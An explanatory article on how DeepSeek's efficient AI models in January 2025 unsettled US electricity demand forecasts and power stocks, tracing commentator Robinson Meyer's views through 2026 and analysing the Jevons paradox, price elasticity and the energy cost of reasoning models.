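# Robinson Meyer on DeepSeek, AI efficiency and electricity demand

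## What did DeepSeek release, and why did it shake forecasts of electricity demand?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that seemed to need far less computing than its American rivals. Within a week, investors were doubting forecasts that AI would sharply increase US electricity demand. Robinson Meyer, who has commented on the release, is the founding executive editor of Heatmap News, a climate and energy publication. He hosts its podcast, Shift Key, with Jesse Jenkins, a professor of energy systems engineering at Princeton. Climate One's *Robinson Meyer*, a short biography, adds that he was a staff writer at The Atlantic and contributes opinion pieces to The New York Times.

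AI models use electricity at two stages. The first is training, which produces the model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The second is inference, the computation the finished model does each time someone uses it. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the amount of computation grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Most of this work happens in data centers, large buildings full of servers that also need power for cooling.

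Grid operators call the electricity demand they must serve "load" and a rise in it "load growth". They forecast both peak load and energy. Peak load, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), is the highest demand at any one moment, and it determines how many power plants a region needs. Energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total electricity used over a year.

### How developers' plans become a forecast

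For decades, US power demand hardly grew. Data centers changed this, partly because a single one can use so much power. In early 2024, Amazon bought a campus in Pennsylvania that could draw up to 960 MW, close to half the output of the nuclear plant beside it. A forecaster who extrapolates from population, weather and the economy will miss projects like that, so grid operators ask about them directly.

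PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 65 million customers in and around the mid-Atlantic states. Each year it asks local utilities about large changes in load that it may not know of (PJM, *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement*, 2025). The utilities reply with the projects in their areas, most of them data centers. PJM then reduces the requests, as Mooney (2024) describes in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2025 Load Forecast*. It accepted load that was already in service or under construction, or that had a signed service agreement or an identified tenant. Where a request stated the most a site could ever draw, PJM counted 70 to 90% of it. It spread the arrival of data center load over three to four years or more, and compared the result with an outside vendor's forecast. A developer's request for 1,000 MW might enter the forecast as 800 MW, arriving in stages. The preliminary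 total for 2030 was about 14,400 MW below what the utilities had requested, but about 17,100 MW above the amount in the previous year's forecast.

Mooney's list has no step for estimating how much computing AI models will need. Any judgment about that entered through the developers' own plans or the vendor's forecast. A leap in AI efficiency would therefore lower PJM's numbers mainly after developers had withdrawn or shrunk their requests, which could take a year or more to show. (PJM later tightened the rules. PJM's *Large Load Adjustment Requests Summary* (2025) imposes a ramp of at least 36 months and counts 70% of final capacity unless there is support for a different figure.)

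### The forecasts as they stood

News reports that week quoted a national estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, and projected 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12%. They multiplied the number of servers by the power each one draws, then added cooling. Unlike a count of requests for power, this method can't be inflated by developers still shopping for a provider. The range is wide because it covers different assumptions about how many AI chips manufacturers would ship, how intensively operators would run them and how they would cool them. Better algorithms could affect the first two.

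According to the Berkeley report, data center electricity use barely grew between about 2010 and 2016, when it stood near 60 TWh a year. The industry expanded a great deal in that time, but electricity use stayed nearly flat because operators moved work into large shared facilities, improved their cooling and left fewer servers idle. Then AI servers became numerous enough to affect the total, and consumption grew by 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Efficiency kept pace with demand in the first period but not in the second, so someone arguing about DeepSeek could cite either period.

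PJM published its new forecast on Friday, 24 January 2025, one trading day before the sell-off. PJM (2025) projected a summer peak of 209,923 MW in 2035, an increase of 55,779 MW, or about 36%, in ten years. The figure for 2030 was 9.5% higher than in the previous year's report, while the figure for 2025 had changed by only 0.4%, so nearly all of the revision concerned load that did not yet exist. PJM also expected annual energy use to grow faster than the peak, by about 59% over the decade, as one would expect from customers that run day and night.

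Other forecasters also expected demand to rise, but by different amounts. Argus Media's *DeepSeek undermines AI power demand forecasts* (2025) reported that the consultancy McKinsey expected data centers to use 606 TWh in 2030, up from 147 TWh in 2023. Estimates of past use differed too, with McKinsey's 2023 figure about a sixth lower than Berkeley's.

In a note to clients quoted by the trade publication Utility Dive, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that AI represented about 75% of "overall U.S. demand forecasts" through 2030–35 in most projections. They presumably meant 75% of the expected growth in demand, since the Berkeley report put data centers of every kind at no more than 12% of US electricity in 2028. If so, a mistake about AI would remove most of the expected growth but leave most existing demand untouched. Investors in power companies had been paying for that growth.

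Some researchers already thought the estimates were too high. Stephen Jarvis, an economist at the London School of Economics, called them "gargantuan" and suspected they reflected utilities' wish to invest in the grid, according to *DeepSeek's AI model just upended the white-hot US power market*, a Bloomberg story in Gulf News.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base version, rewarding it when its final answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. R1's results were close to those of OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition for high school students, compared with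 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1.

The cost surprised people. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The company measured its computing in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and converted these to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The revised text of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does the same for the reasoning model.

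| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1: all stages, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The famous figure of $5.6 million is thus for V3, and turning V3 into R1 added about 5% to it. The $5.6 million also covers less than many readers assumed. The V3 report says that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. It leaves out salaries too, since it is only chip-hours multiplied by a rental price. R1's total likewise omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used a different type of chip.

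McDermott and O'Brien (2025), in *DeepSeek says it built its chatbot cheap*, noted that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research, but they still compared it with the "multiple billions" that went into ChatGPT and other well-known systems. It is fairer to compare final training runs. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly $100 million, about 18 times that of V3. The investor Jeffrey Emanuel, whose blog post circulated widely that weekend, suggested that DeepSeek's models may have cost 45 times less to train than the leading American ones. Both ratios are outsiders' estimates, but even the smaller one would be a large saving.

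Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into separate blocks, the experts. For each token, a small routing component scores the experts, and only the highest-scoring ones run, along with a few shared experts that always run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion (5.5%) for any one token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 30 to 40 billion parameters, while drawing on a much larger store of learned material. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and the router has to spread the work evenly, or some chips will sit idle while others are overloaded.

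The idea was several years old. DeepSeek refined the routing and combined it with other efficiency measures, including arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up less space, and a way to compress what the model stores about the text it has processed so far. The routing saves computation in both training and inference, while the compression helps mainly in inference.

### The sell-off of 27 January

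On Monday, 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Good (2025), writing for S&P Global, recorded larger percentage falls for three companies that own power plants and sell into competitive markets: more than 28% for Vistra, 21.6% for Talen Energy and nearly 21% for Constellation Energy. Gas companies fell as well, because gas was the fuel most likely to supply the new electricity demand. During the day's trading, the gas producer EQT was down 9% and the pipeline operator Energy Transfer about 7%, according to Reuters' *US power stocks plummet as DeepSeek raises data center demand doubts* (2025).

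Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power ended the day higher, according to Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout*. These are mostly regulated utilities, which earn an approved return on what they build. The heaviest losses fell on companies whose share prices had come to include future sales to data centers at a premium. Jefferies's valuation of Constellation, for example, allowed for a 50% chance that the company would sell three-quarters of its nuclear output at $80 per megawatt-hour. Julien Dumoulin-Smith, who led the Jefferies team, attributed the rout to "expectations for how many data center deals can get signed". Shares thus fell because investors had become less optimistic about contracts, and the falls followed a long rise. Vistra and Talen still traded at more than twice their price of a year before.

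Investors who sold reasoned roughly that DeepSeek had matched American models with much less computing, and that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, could copy its published methods. They would then need fewer chips and data centers, and the data centers would need less power and gas. Analysts at Evercore ISI told Reuters they expected "a more moderated demand" if DeepSeek's claims proved true.

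### Three claims in one

That chain of reasoning joins a claim about training, a claim about use and a claim about total electricity. A simple identity helps to keep them apart:

*total electricity for AI = (training runs × electricity per run) + (answers × electricity per answer)*

DeepSeek's cost tables bear on one of these four quantities, the electricity per training run, and only indirectly, since they list chip-hours and dollars. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, drew a little over one kilowatt, training V3 used roughly 3 gigawatt-hours, or about one part in 60,000 of what US data centers used in 2023. A run 45 times larger would still have used less than a tenth of one percent, so no single run could account for the growth in the forecasts. Training as a whole used more electricity than this suggests, because companies make many experimental runs and had been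 planning much bigger ones.

The evidence that V3 is cheaper to use, as well as to train, comes more from its design than from its training cost. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so it needs less computation per token than a dense model of the same total size. But the electricity used per answer also depends on the number of tokens, and R1 writes a great many. A model can therefore be cheap to train and use little electricity per token, yet still use more electricity per question than the chatbot it replaces.

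The claim about total electricity depends on how many training runs and answers there will be once both are cheaper, which no technical report could establish. The sellers assumed these numbers would stay roughly the same. But John Larsen of the research firm Rhodium Group, in comments to Axios for *DeepSeek shakes up the energy-AI equation*, thought that although DeepSeek had shown training could take far less electricity than people had supposed, cheaper inference might lead consumers to use AI "a lot more", raising demand. J.P. Morgan's wealth management strategists made a similar point on the day of the sell-off, citing the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use of a resource. Evercore also allowed that faster adoption could still support power demand.

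Himali Parmar of the consultancy ICF told Utility Dive that it was too early to tell whether existing projections properly accounted for gains in model efficiency. If a forecaster had assumed that AI would need steadily less computing per task, the forecast already included some of DeepSeek's improvement. Only the part that came sooner or went further than expected was a reason to revise it.

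## What did Robinson Meyer say about it, and how has his reading of the forecasts changed?

Meyer's most direct known remarks about DeepSeek date from February 2026, more than a year after the sell-off. In 2024 he had thought the forecasts overblown, but by February 2026 he accepted that data centers were driving a large buildout. No article about DeepSeek under his byline has been found from January 2025, and several views from that time that seem to be his are his co-host's or Heatmap's.

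### Doubts in 2024

In April 2024, Meyer and Jenkins interviewed Jonathan Koomey, an independent researcher who studies the electricity use of computing, for the Heatmap episode *A Skeptic’s Take on AI and Energy Growth* (2024). Utilities and technology companies had been arguing for some months that AI would overwhelm electricity markets. According to the episode's description, they discussed whether this was true or "a sales pitch meant to build more gas plants".

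One reason to be suspicious of high forecasts was that regulated utilities can profit from them even if the load arrives late, provided regulators let them charge customers for the new plants. That doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Koomey's argument drew on history as well as motives, since the conversation covered the long record of anxiety about computing's energy use. Koomey's *I appeared on the Shift Key Podcast on April 3, 2024* describes the episode's focus as load forecasts, and the show notes link to a report on how earlier electricity demand forecasts turned out. The best precedent for his side is probably the period from 2010 to 2016, when data centers multiplied but their electricity use barely grew.

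The "sales pitch" line is weak evidence of what Meyer believed, because it is a question in an unsigned description. An article he signed the same year is better evidence. According to a summary by getAbstract, a service that condenses books and articles, Meyer (2024), in *Is AI Really About to Devour All Our Energy?*, subtitled "There is precedent for this panic", warned that overblown predictions from policymakers, technology executives and the media could create a false sense of alarm. The summary mentions similar worries about the internet in the late 1990s. Meyer also thought the alarm could worsen climate change, presumably because utilities might build gas plants for customers who never came and then keep running them.

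In 2026, Meyer gave another reason for the uncertainty of those months. When he and his colleagues first took up the data center story, he recalled, nobody knew whether the load growth would appear, because Nvidia was announcing a chip that used 90% or 99% less electricity. He was speaking loosely, and must have meant electricity for a given amount of computing. Computing would have to grow more than tenfold to raise total electricity use with a 90% saving, and more than a hundredfold with a 99% saving. By his account, the question about efficiency arose from hardware in early 2024, nearly a year before DeepSeek's release.

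### January to March 2025

Heatmap covered the sell-off the same day in *China’s DeepSeek Ends the Party for U.S. Energy Stocks*. Nothing identifies Meyer as the author. The article reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had posted a link to the Wikipedia page on the Jevons paradox late the night before and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Nadella had an interest in the matter, having just told CNBC that he had the money for his $80 billion of planned spending. The article made no forecast of its own, concluding that the effect of cheaper AI on real investment "remains to be seen" and that the market did not yet seem to agree with Nadella.

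That week, in *Will DeepSeek upend AI energy demand?*, a newsletter from the clean energy site Canary Media, Krawczyk credited Heatmap with the point that a cheap and efficient model could create a great deal of new energy demand. She did not name Meyer, and if she meant the sell-off article, the argument was Nadella's.

Jenkins did comment under his own name in *‘Game changer’?*, an article for E&E News in which Marshall (2025) quoted him as saying that DeepSeek "could be a game changer" and might reset expectations for the sector. He thought the model might be "an order of magnitude more efficient", which fits the figures in the same article. DeepSeek reportedly claimed to use 10 to 40 times less energy than similar American technology, and Nature reported that DeepSeek's model had needed about 11 times less computing than a comparable one from Meta. But Ayse Coskun, a computing researcher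 at Boston University, told Marshall that DeepSeek's system used about as much energy as its competitors when answering a question. If she was right, the tenfold saving applied to training and would do little to reduce the electricity used for inference. Jenkins's comment was conditional, and there is no sign that Meyer shared his view.

The two hosts returned to data centers in an episode with Peter Freed, who directed energy strategy at Meta from 2014 to 2024 and now advises investors and companies at the Near Horizon Group. Heatmap published the episode, *What's Really Holding Back New Data Centers* (2025), on 26 March. Meyer later placed the conversation in February, "right after DeepSeek", but at least part of it was probably recorded later, because the show notes link Jenkins's closing recommendation to a news story of 24 March.

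DeepSeek doesn't appear in the episode's description, which starts from the premise that technology companies are already trying to buy as much electricity as large cities use. The hosts therefore ask what limits data center construction in 2025, whether the companies are running out of natural gas to burn, and whether AI could bring about an accidental return to coal. A year earlier, with Koomey, they had asked whether the demand was real. They hadn't dropped that question altogether, since the show notes refer listeners to the Koomey episode and to an article Freed co-wrote on reducing speculation in data center projects. The Jevons paradox also came up, but Freed remembers Jenkins as the one who explained it, "very professorially".

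### The exchange of February 2026

Meyer interviewed Freed again on 23 February 2026, this time without Jenkins, and Heatmap released the conversation as a podcast two days later. News reports on the day of the interview suggested that DeepSeek was about to release its next model, and Meyer used them to bring up the previous one. He said it had shocked people because it "seemed to use so much less electricity" than the American frontier models of the time. He was right to say "seemed", because DeepSeek's cost tables did not measure electricity.

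He then defined the Jevons paradox, warning that he was simplifying a great deal. He said that as something becomes cheaper and needs less energy, people tend to use more of it instead of taking the savings as a lower energy bill. This is a little looser than the standard definition, which requires total energy use to rise, but Meyer's mention of "overall energy usage" suggests that he had the total in mind.

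He asked Freed whether the idea that AI would be subject to the paradox had "borne out", or whether all the use had "been at these frontier models". The distinction matters because electricity use could grow in either case. Suppose a company sends a million questions a month to a frontier model, and a new model can answer them with a tenth of the electricity. If the company switches and finds so many new uses that it sends 15 million questions, its electricity use rises by half because of the more efficient model. But if it stays with the frontier model and sends two million questions because that model has improved, its electricity use doubles for reasons unrelated to the efficient model. Someone who knew only that efficient models had appeared and electricity use had risen couldn't tell which of these had happened.

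"Jevons is holding," Freed said in answer to the first half. "It's happening." He pointed to efficiency gains in data center design and, more importantly, in algorithms and chips, and said AI consumption had kept climbing, if anything faster than before. He granted that the paradox had applied only selectively through history, but thought that "by all accounts" it applied here.

Freed did not say whether the use had stayed with frontier models, and Meyer did not press him. This makes the verdict weaker than it sounds. Freed inferred that the paradox linked rising efficiency to rising consumption, but the company that never switched models would show both trends too. He also said he was not an economist and couldn't remember the statistics on chip efficiency. He spent ten years buying energy for one of the largest data center operators, so he is a good witness to the strength of demand, but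 its cause is harder to see from that position.

Meyer replied with his recollection about Nvidia's chips. He said they were now reaching data centers, though they remained expensive and scarce, and it was "not like the load growth story has gone away" as they spread. This is his clearest statement on efficiency and the forecasts. His point was that a large gain in efficiency had not ended the load growth story, though such a gain had once seemed a good reason to doubt it. He did not say that efficiency had caused the growth, or that the growth had matched anyone's forecast.

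### Other reasons to doubt the forecasts

Forecasts can be too high even if AI demand is as strong as Freed believes, because they can include many projects that will never be built. Meyer opened the 2026 interview with this subject. He reminded Freed of a phrase from their first conversation, "two guys in a pickup truck", which referred to people who declared themselves data center developers and whose projects then entered the forecasts. He asked whether this "speculative froth" had begun to clear.

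Freed's answer was yes and no. Some projects from 2024, especially those of inexperienced developers, were failing because of permits, local opposition or trouble raising money. Others faced such long waits for a grid connection that their developers would probably give up. He expected perhaps 10% of the projects proposed around the country to become fully built data center campuses. But new proposals kept coming, and he still took calls from people who wanted to turn a refrigerated warehouse into a data center. Newcomers were now more likely to find an experienced partner first.

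The 10% figure is Freed's judgment, and he gave no calculation for it. He was counting only projects that reach their full planned extent, and projects vary enormously in size, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the forecast load will fail to appear. A campus that stops after its first phase would count as a failure while still drawing a good deal of power. Grid operators such as PJM also screen out many proposals before they publish a forecast. If most of the projects that fail are ones PJM had already left out, its forecast could be about right even with a 10% success rate. The estimate is a much stronger objection to totals that add up developers' announcements.

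The timing of load growth is also uncertain. Freed had never believed that power would be the main obstacle, and he said developers were getting around the shortage of large gas turbines by installing various smaller engines and turbines. He was more worried about the shortage of skilled electricians in many markets and slow deliveries of transformers and circuit breakers. These problems could delay load growth by years without reducing demand for AI.

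Many developers were also building gas plants on their own sites, nearly always as what Freed called a "bridge to grid", a temporary supply until a grid connection is ready. Such a data center uses electricity from its first day, but the grid doesn't have to serve it until later, so load growth on the grid may lag behind the growth in AI's electricity use. Flexible data centers also complicate forecasts of peak load. Freed said Google had repeatedly shown that a data center can change how much power it draws by adjusting its computing, and that batteries can achieve much of the same effect. If other companies did this during the hours of highest demand, a region would need fewer power plants to supply the same annual energy. Few companies besides Google had managed it at scale.

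A November 2025 episode of Heatmap's Shift Key, *How Clean Energy Could Prepare for an AI Bubble*, covered the financial risks of the boom with Advait Arun, who researches energy finance. The show notes again refer listeners to the Koomey episode, but a bubble is a different kind of risk. Koomey's historical argument concerns computing that grows while engineers hold down its electricity use. In a bubble, investors pay for more data centers than the eventual revenue can support, and construction stops when they lose confidence, however much electricity each chip uses. Finished data centers might then stand partly idle.

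Meyer was still unsure about the economics three months later. On the day he recorded his second interview with Freed, the S&P 500 fell by more than 1%, which he blamed on a memo in which an investment firm argued that AI would succeed so well that it would cause mass unemployment and a recession. He took the reaction as a sign that "nobody knows what's going on with it", and thought the same was true of data centers, which were changing in ways very hard to track. But in the same introduction, he told listeners that data centers would receive $600 billion to $700 billion of investment that year.

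### "A foregone conclusion"

By May 2026 he had become more definite. His guest for Heatmap's *Nvidia's Case for Why AI Will Cut Emissions* was Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability. (The automatic transcript gives the date as Tuesday, 26 March, but Meyer calls it the second unofficial day of summer, which must mean 26 May, the day after Memorial Day.) Meyer told Parker that the investment in AI infrastructure was going to happen because AI was "too valuable" and "too obviously useful" for it not to, and that a surge in electricity demand would obviously follow. He said the AI story was to some degree "a foregone conclusion", and asked what would have to be true over the next five years for AI to have been good for the climate.

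Parker replied that the answer depended mostly on how widely people used AI to save energy elsewhere. He said that AI used less than 1% of the world's electricity, and that one of Nvidia's manufacturing partners in Mexico had used AI to cut its energy use by 30%. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in making this argument, and one factory is weak evidence for a claim about whole industries. Meyer replied that the 1% figure was "about to go up a lot".

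Later in Heatmap's transcript, Meyer asked how much of AI's energy use came from large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and how much from other applications, such as drug discovery and manufacturing. Parker called consumer chatbots one small use case and said that the categories overlapped, but he gave no breakdown. Meyer had not received a direct answer to his similar, earlier question about frontier models either.

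Part of the difficulty is that the companies publish little data. In a summer 2026 edition of Heatmap Daily, his evening newsletter, Meyer wrote that Google was the only AI company to have estimated its emissions per prompt, and that no company had published emissions per token or shown how they varied between models. A Google spokesperson told Heatmap that the industry had very little consensus on how to measure these things. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell which models account for the growth.

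Most of that newsletter concerned the economy. Meyer was struck by how many American trends were driven by data centers and the return of electricity demand. US emissions rose by more than 2% in 2025, which he attributed to higher power demand and more coal-fired generation. He attributed the higher demand to new factories, data centers and record summer cooling. Some of the factories served the boom, including semiconductor plants and the Ford and General Motors lines that now made batteries for the grid. Builders had spent almost $60 billion on data centers in a year, more than on all other office buildings combined. Together with power plants, electricity infrastructure and certain kinds of electronics manufacturing, data centers made up a third of private non-residential construction, the largest share since the data began in 2014.

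Meyer thought the boom could slow. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just lost 8% of its market value after raising its spending plans, and he warned that if the boom slowed "in earnest", the effects would reach well beyond one company's budget. This is slightly at odds with his phrase "a foregone conclusion", but he had qualified it with "to some degree", so he probably meant only that the current round of investment was certain.

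### Did DeepSeek change his mind?

In 2024 Meyer warned about overblown predictions, but by 2026 he expected a surge in demand and was asking how it would affect the climate. There is little evidence that DeepSeek caused this change. The premise of his program had already shifted by March 2025, before there had been much time to see how people would respond to cheaper models. The reason he gave in 2026 for thinking the investment inevitable was that AI is useful, which could be true whether or not the Jevons paradox applies. His example of efficiency failing to end the load growth story was Nvidia's chips rather than DeepSeek.

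DeepSeek may still have played a smaller part in changing Meyer's view. Its efficiency gain frightened investors, but the companies kept building, which could reasonably make anyone less likely to expect the next gain to stop them. Meyer's remark about the chips follows this logic, but he has not said that DeepSeek persuaded him. The simpler explanation is that he watched the spending and construction continue for two years.

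Meyer accepts that load will grow, but in these interviews and articles he didn't endorse any particular projection, such as PJM's or Berkeley's. Someone can expect electricity demand to surge and still think the published numbers are too high. Freed, who was very confident about the paradox, also expected most proposed data centers never to reach their planned size.

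## When does more efficient AI raise total electricity use?

The Jevons paradox, which Freed thought was holding for AI, began as an argument about coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's industrial power might end when its cheap coal ran out. He argued that more efficient engines would increase coal use. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to assume that a factory that needed half as much coal for the same work would burn half as much, and wrote that "the very contrary is the truth".

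Howson (2025), in *DeepSeek claims to have cured AI's environmental headache*, recounts Jevons's example of the iron industry. If a new furnace makes a ton of iron with less coal, iron becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. The extra iron lowers the price, so customers buy more. Jevons expected the additional furnaces to burn more coal than the improvement had saved.

This works by lowering the price of iron, and coal was a large part of the cost of making it. Electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of AI. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that rents for $2 an hour uses about 10 cents of electricity in that hour. Better cooling saves only electricity, so it would hardly change the price of an answer and would lead to little extra use. DeepSeek's methods also saved chip time, which makes up far more of the price, so Jevons's argument applies more strongly to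 them.

### From rebound to paradox

Efficiency gains often save less than an engineer would calculate. Suppose someone buys a car that needs half the fuel per mile and then drives 20% further. Fuel use falls to 60% of its old level instead of 50%, so the driver loses a fifth of the expected saving. Economists call this a rebound effect of 20%. A 100% rebound cancels the whole saving, and above 100% total fuel use rises, which is the Jevons paradox.

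For AI, total electricity is the number of uses multiplied by the electricity per use. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g*, and the price per use falls by the same factor. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If it stays constant over the whole price change, use grows by a factor of *g* to the power *ε*, while electricity per use falls to 1/*g*. Therefore:

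*new total ÷ old total = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)*

The total rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, derive the same condition from spending: if the price equals the cost of supply, a fall in cost raises total spending only when elasticity is above 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency would have these effects:

| Price elasticity | Use | Total electricity | Rebound effect |
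|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 32% of the old level | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as high | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high | 340% |

Use rises in every row, so a boom in the use of AI is not enough to establish the paradox.

The table assumes that providers pass on their savings in full. If a provider with a tenfold efficiency gain cut its price only fourfold, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise use eightfold, and electricity use would fall by a fifth. The table also assumes that nothing else increases demand. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, but better models also increase use fivefold. Total electricity use then rises by 58%, though it would have risen much more without the tenfold efficiency gain. Meyer raised this possibility when he asked whether the growth had come from frontier models.

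### Estimates of the elasticity

In January 2025, nobody had a good estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI. Demirer and colleagues later estimated it using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Simply comparing prices and use is misleading, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. The researchers therefore compared companies that host the same open model at different prices, so that model quality couldn't explain why one host sold more than another. They estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on the statistical controls, compared with 0.55 when they did not control for the model.

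An elasticity of 1.11 would mean that a tenfold efficiency gain raises electricity use by about 29%. But this figure describes demand for one model at one host. When that host cuts its price, some of its new business comes from customers switching from other hosts, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter also automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the elasticity of the whole market must be substantially smaller, and that their results are evidence against the paradox in the short run.

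In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two new models for about three weeks, and their daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6 and 13.8 times, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of the share they gained came from other companies' models, so their growth greatly overstates how much total demand responded to the discounts. Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for individual products. If that applied to the whole market, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise use sixfold and reduce electricity use to about 60% of its old level.

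These figures describe developers who pay by the token. Someone with a free account or a flat subscription pays nothing for an additional question, so a lower price benefits that person only if the provider loosens its limits or offers a better model. The estimates also cover short periods, and Demirer and colleagues left open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, since companies need time to decide whether to use AI and to build products around it. The long-run elasticity matters more for power plants but is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models had risen. On the formula alone, this would imply an elasticity above 1, but the models also improved greatly in those years.

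### How little one training run reveals

The cost of training V3 caused much of the alarm, but it is a poor indicator of total electricity demand. V3's final training run used roughly 3 gigawatt-hours. In 2023, US data centers used that much about every nine minutes.

Inference can quickly exceed that amount. If each answer used one watt-hour, a round number for illustration, a service that gave 100 million answers a day would reach 3 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025) cites an older figure from Meta, which attributed up to 70% of its AI power use to inference.

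Cheaper training might not reduce the electricity used for training either. A laboratory that keeps the same budget after a tenfold efficiency gain can do ten times as many runs, or one run ten times as large. Its electricity use stays about the same, as in the middle row of the table. If it spends more because of the gain, its electricity use rises. New laboratories may also enter the field. Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* pointed out that DeepSeek came out of a Chinese hedge fund, and suggested that many more companies and research departments could take up AI if computing became cheaper.

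### Electricity per answer

Two days after the sell-off, Chamberlin (2025) published a small test on the website of Neuralwatt, a company that works on the energy use of AI. MIT Technology Review then brought it to a wider audience. He ran the same prompts through Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's version of that model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. DeepSeek had trained its version on R1's output so that it would reason like R1, a technique known as distillation.

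The models used about the same electricity per token, but the reasoning model wrote so much more that it took about twice as long and used 87% more electricity in total. These figures are consistent, since 87% more electricity implies about 87% more tokens, which would take almost twice as long to write at the 4.8% lower speed he measured.

Chamberlin acknowledged an "apples-to-oranges element", since Llama was tuned for chat and the other model for long reasoning. A more serious limitation is that he didn't test R1 itself. The distilled model is dense, so it has none of the savings from R1's mixture of experts, and we can't use the test to work out how much electricity R1 used per answer. The test does isolate the electricity used by long reasoning fairly well, because the two models were the same size and ran on the same chip. The write-up gives no scores for the quality of the answers,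 so we can't judge whether the longer ones were worth the electricity.

A later test avoided the mismatch by switching reasoning on and off within the same model. Across 40 models, reasoning used 30 times more energy on average, Fortune (2025) reported. A slimmed-down version of R1 used 50 watt-hours for a set of prompts without reasoning and 7,626 with it, about 150 times as much. Increases this large can outweigh an efficiency gain. If electricity per token fell tenfold but people switched to answers that used 30 times as many tokens, each answer would use three times as much electricity as before, and total use would rise even if nobody asked more questions.

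Whether this counts as a rebound depends partly on how use is measured. Counting tokens shows an increase in use, while counting answers shows a fall in efficiency. Total electricity use is the same either way, but mixing the two units causes errors. For example, multiplying the saving per token by the number of questions leaves out the effect of longer answers.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, the gains would probably go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments. The elasticity estimates don't establish this prediction. The paper makes a firmer case that better cooling can't hold down electricity use at the most efficient large data centers as it helped to do between 2010 and 2016, because they now need only about 10% more electricity than their computing equipment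 uses.

### The argument in early 2025

John Quigley, a former head of Pennsylvania's environmental protection department, thought DeepSeek had "demolished the justification" for a rapid expansion of gas power. Much of his case, in the post *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* for the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, did not depend on DeepSeek. He cited analysis suggesting that data centers would add only a third of the load that the grid operator PJM had forecast, and the fact that renewables and storage made up over 97% of the projects waiting to connect to the grid. If the forecasts were this uncertain, it made sense to wait before building plants that customers might have to pay for over decades.

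The DeepSeek part of the case was weaker. Quigley wrote that the model might need as little as 2% of the usual chips, hardware and energy, which is close to Emanuel's estimate, but that estimate covered only the cost of training. Quigley also conceded that cheaper AI would probably raise power requirements in the long run, and limited his argument to the short and medium run. Economists would expect the long run to differ, since demand usually responds more strongly when people have time to adjust. But a gas plant takes years to build and then runs for decades, so it would operate mostly in the period when he expected higher demand. Brookings, a think tank, reported that American companies had recommitted to building within six months.

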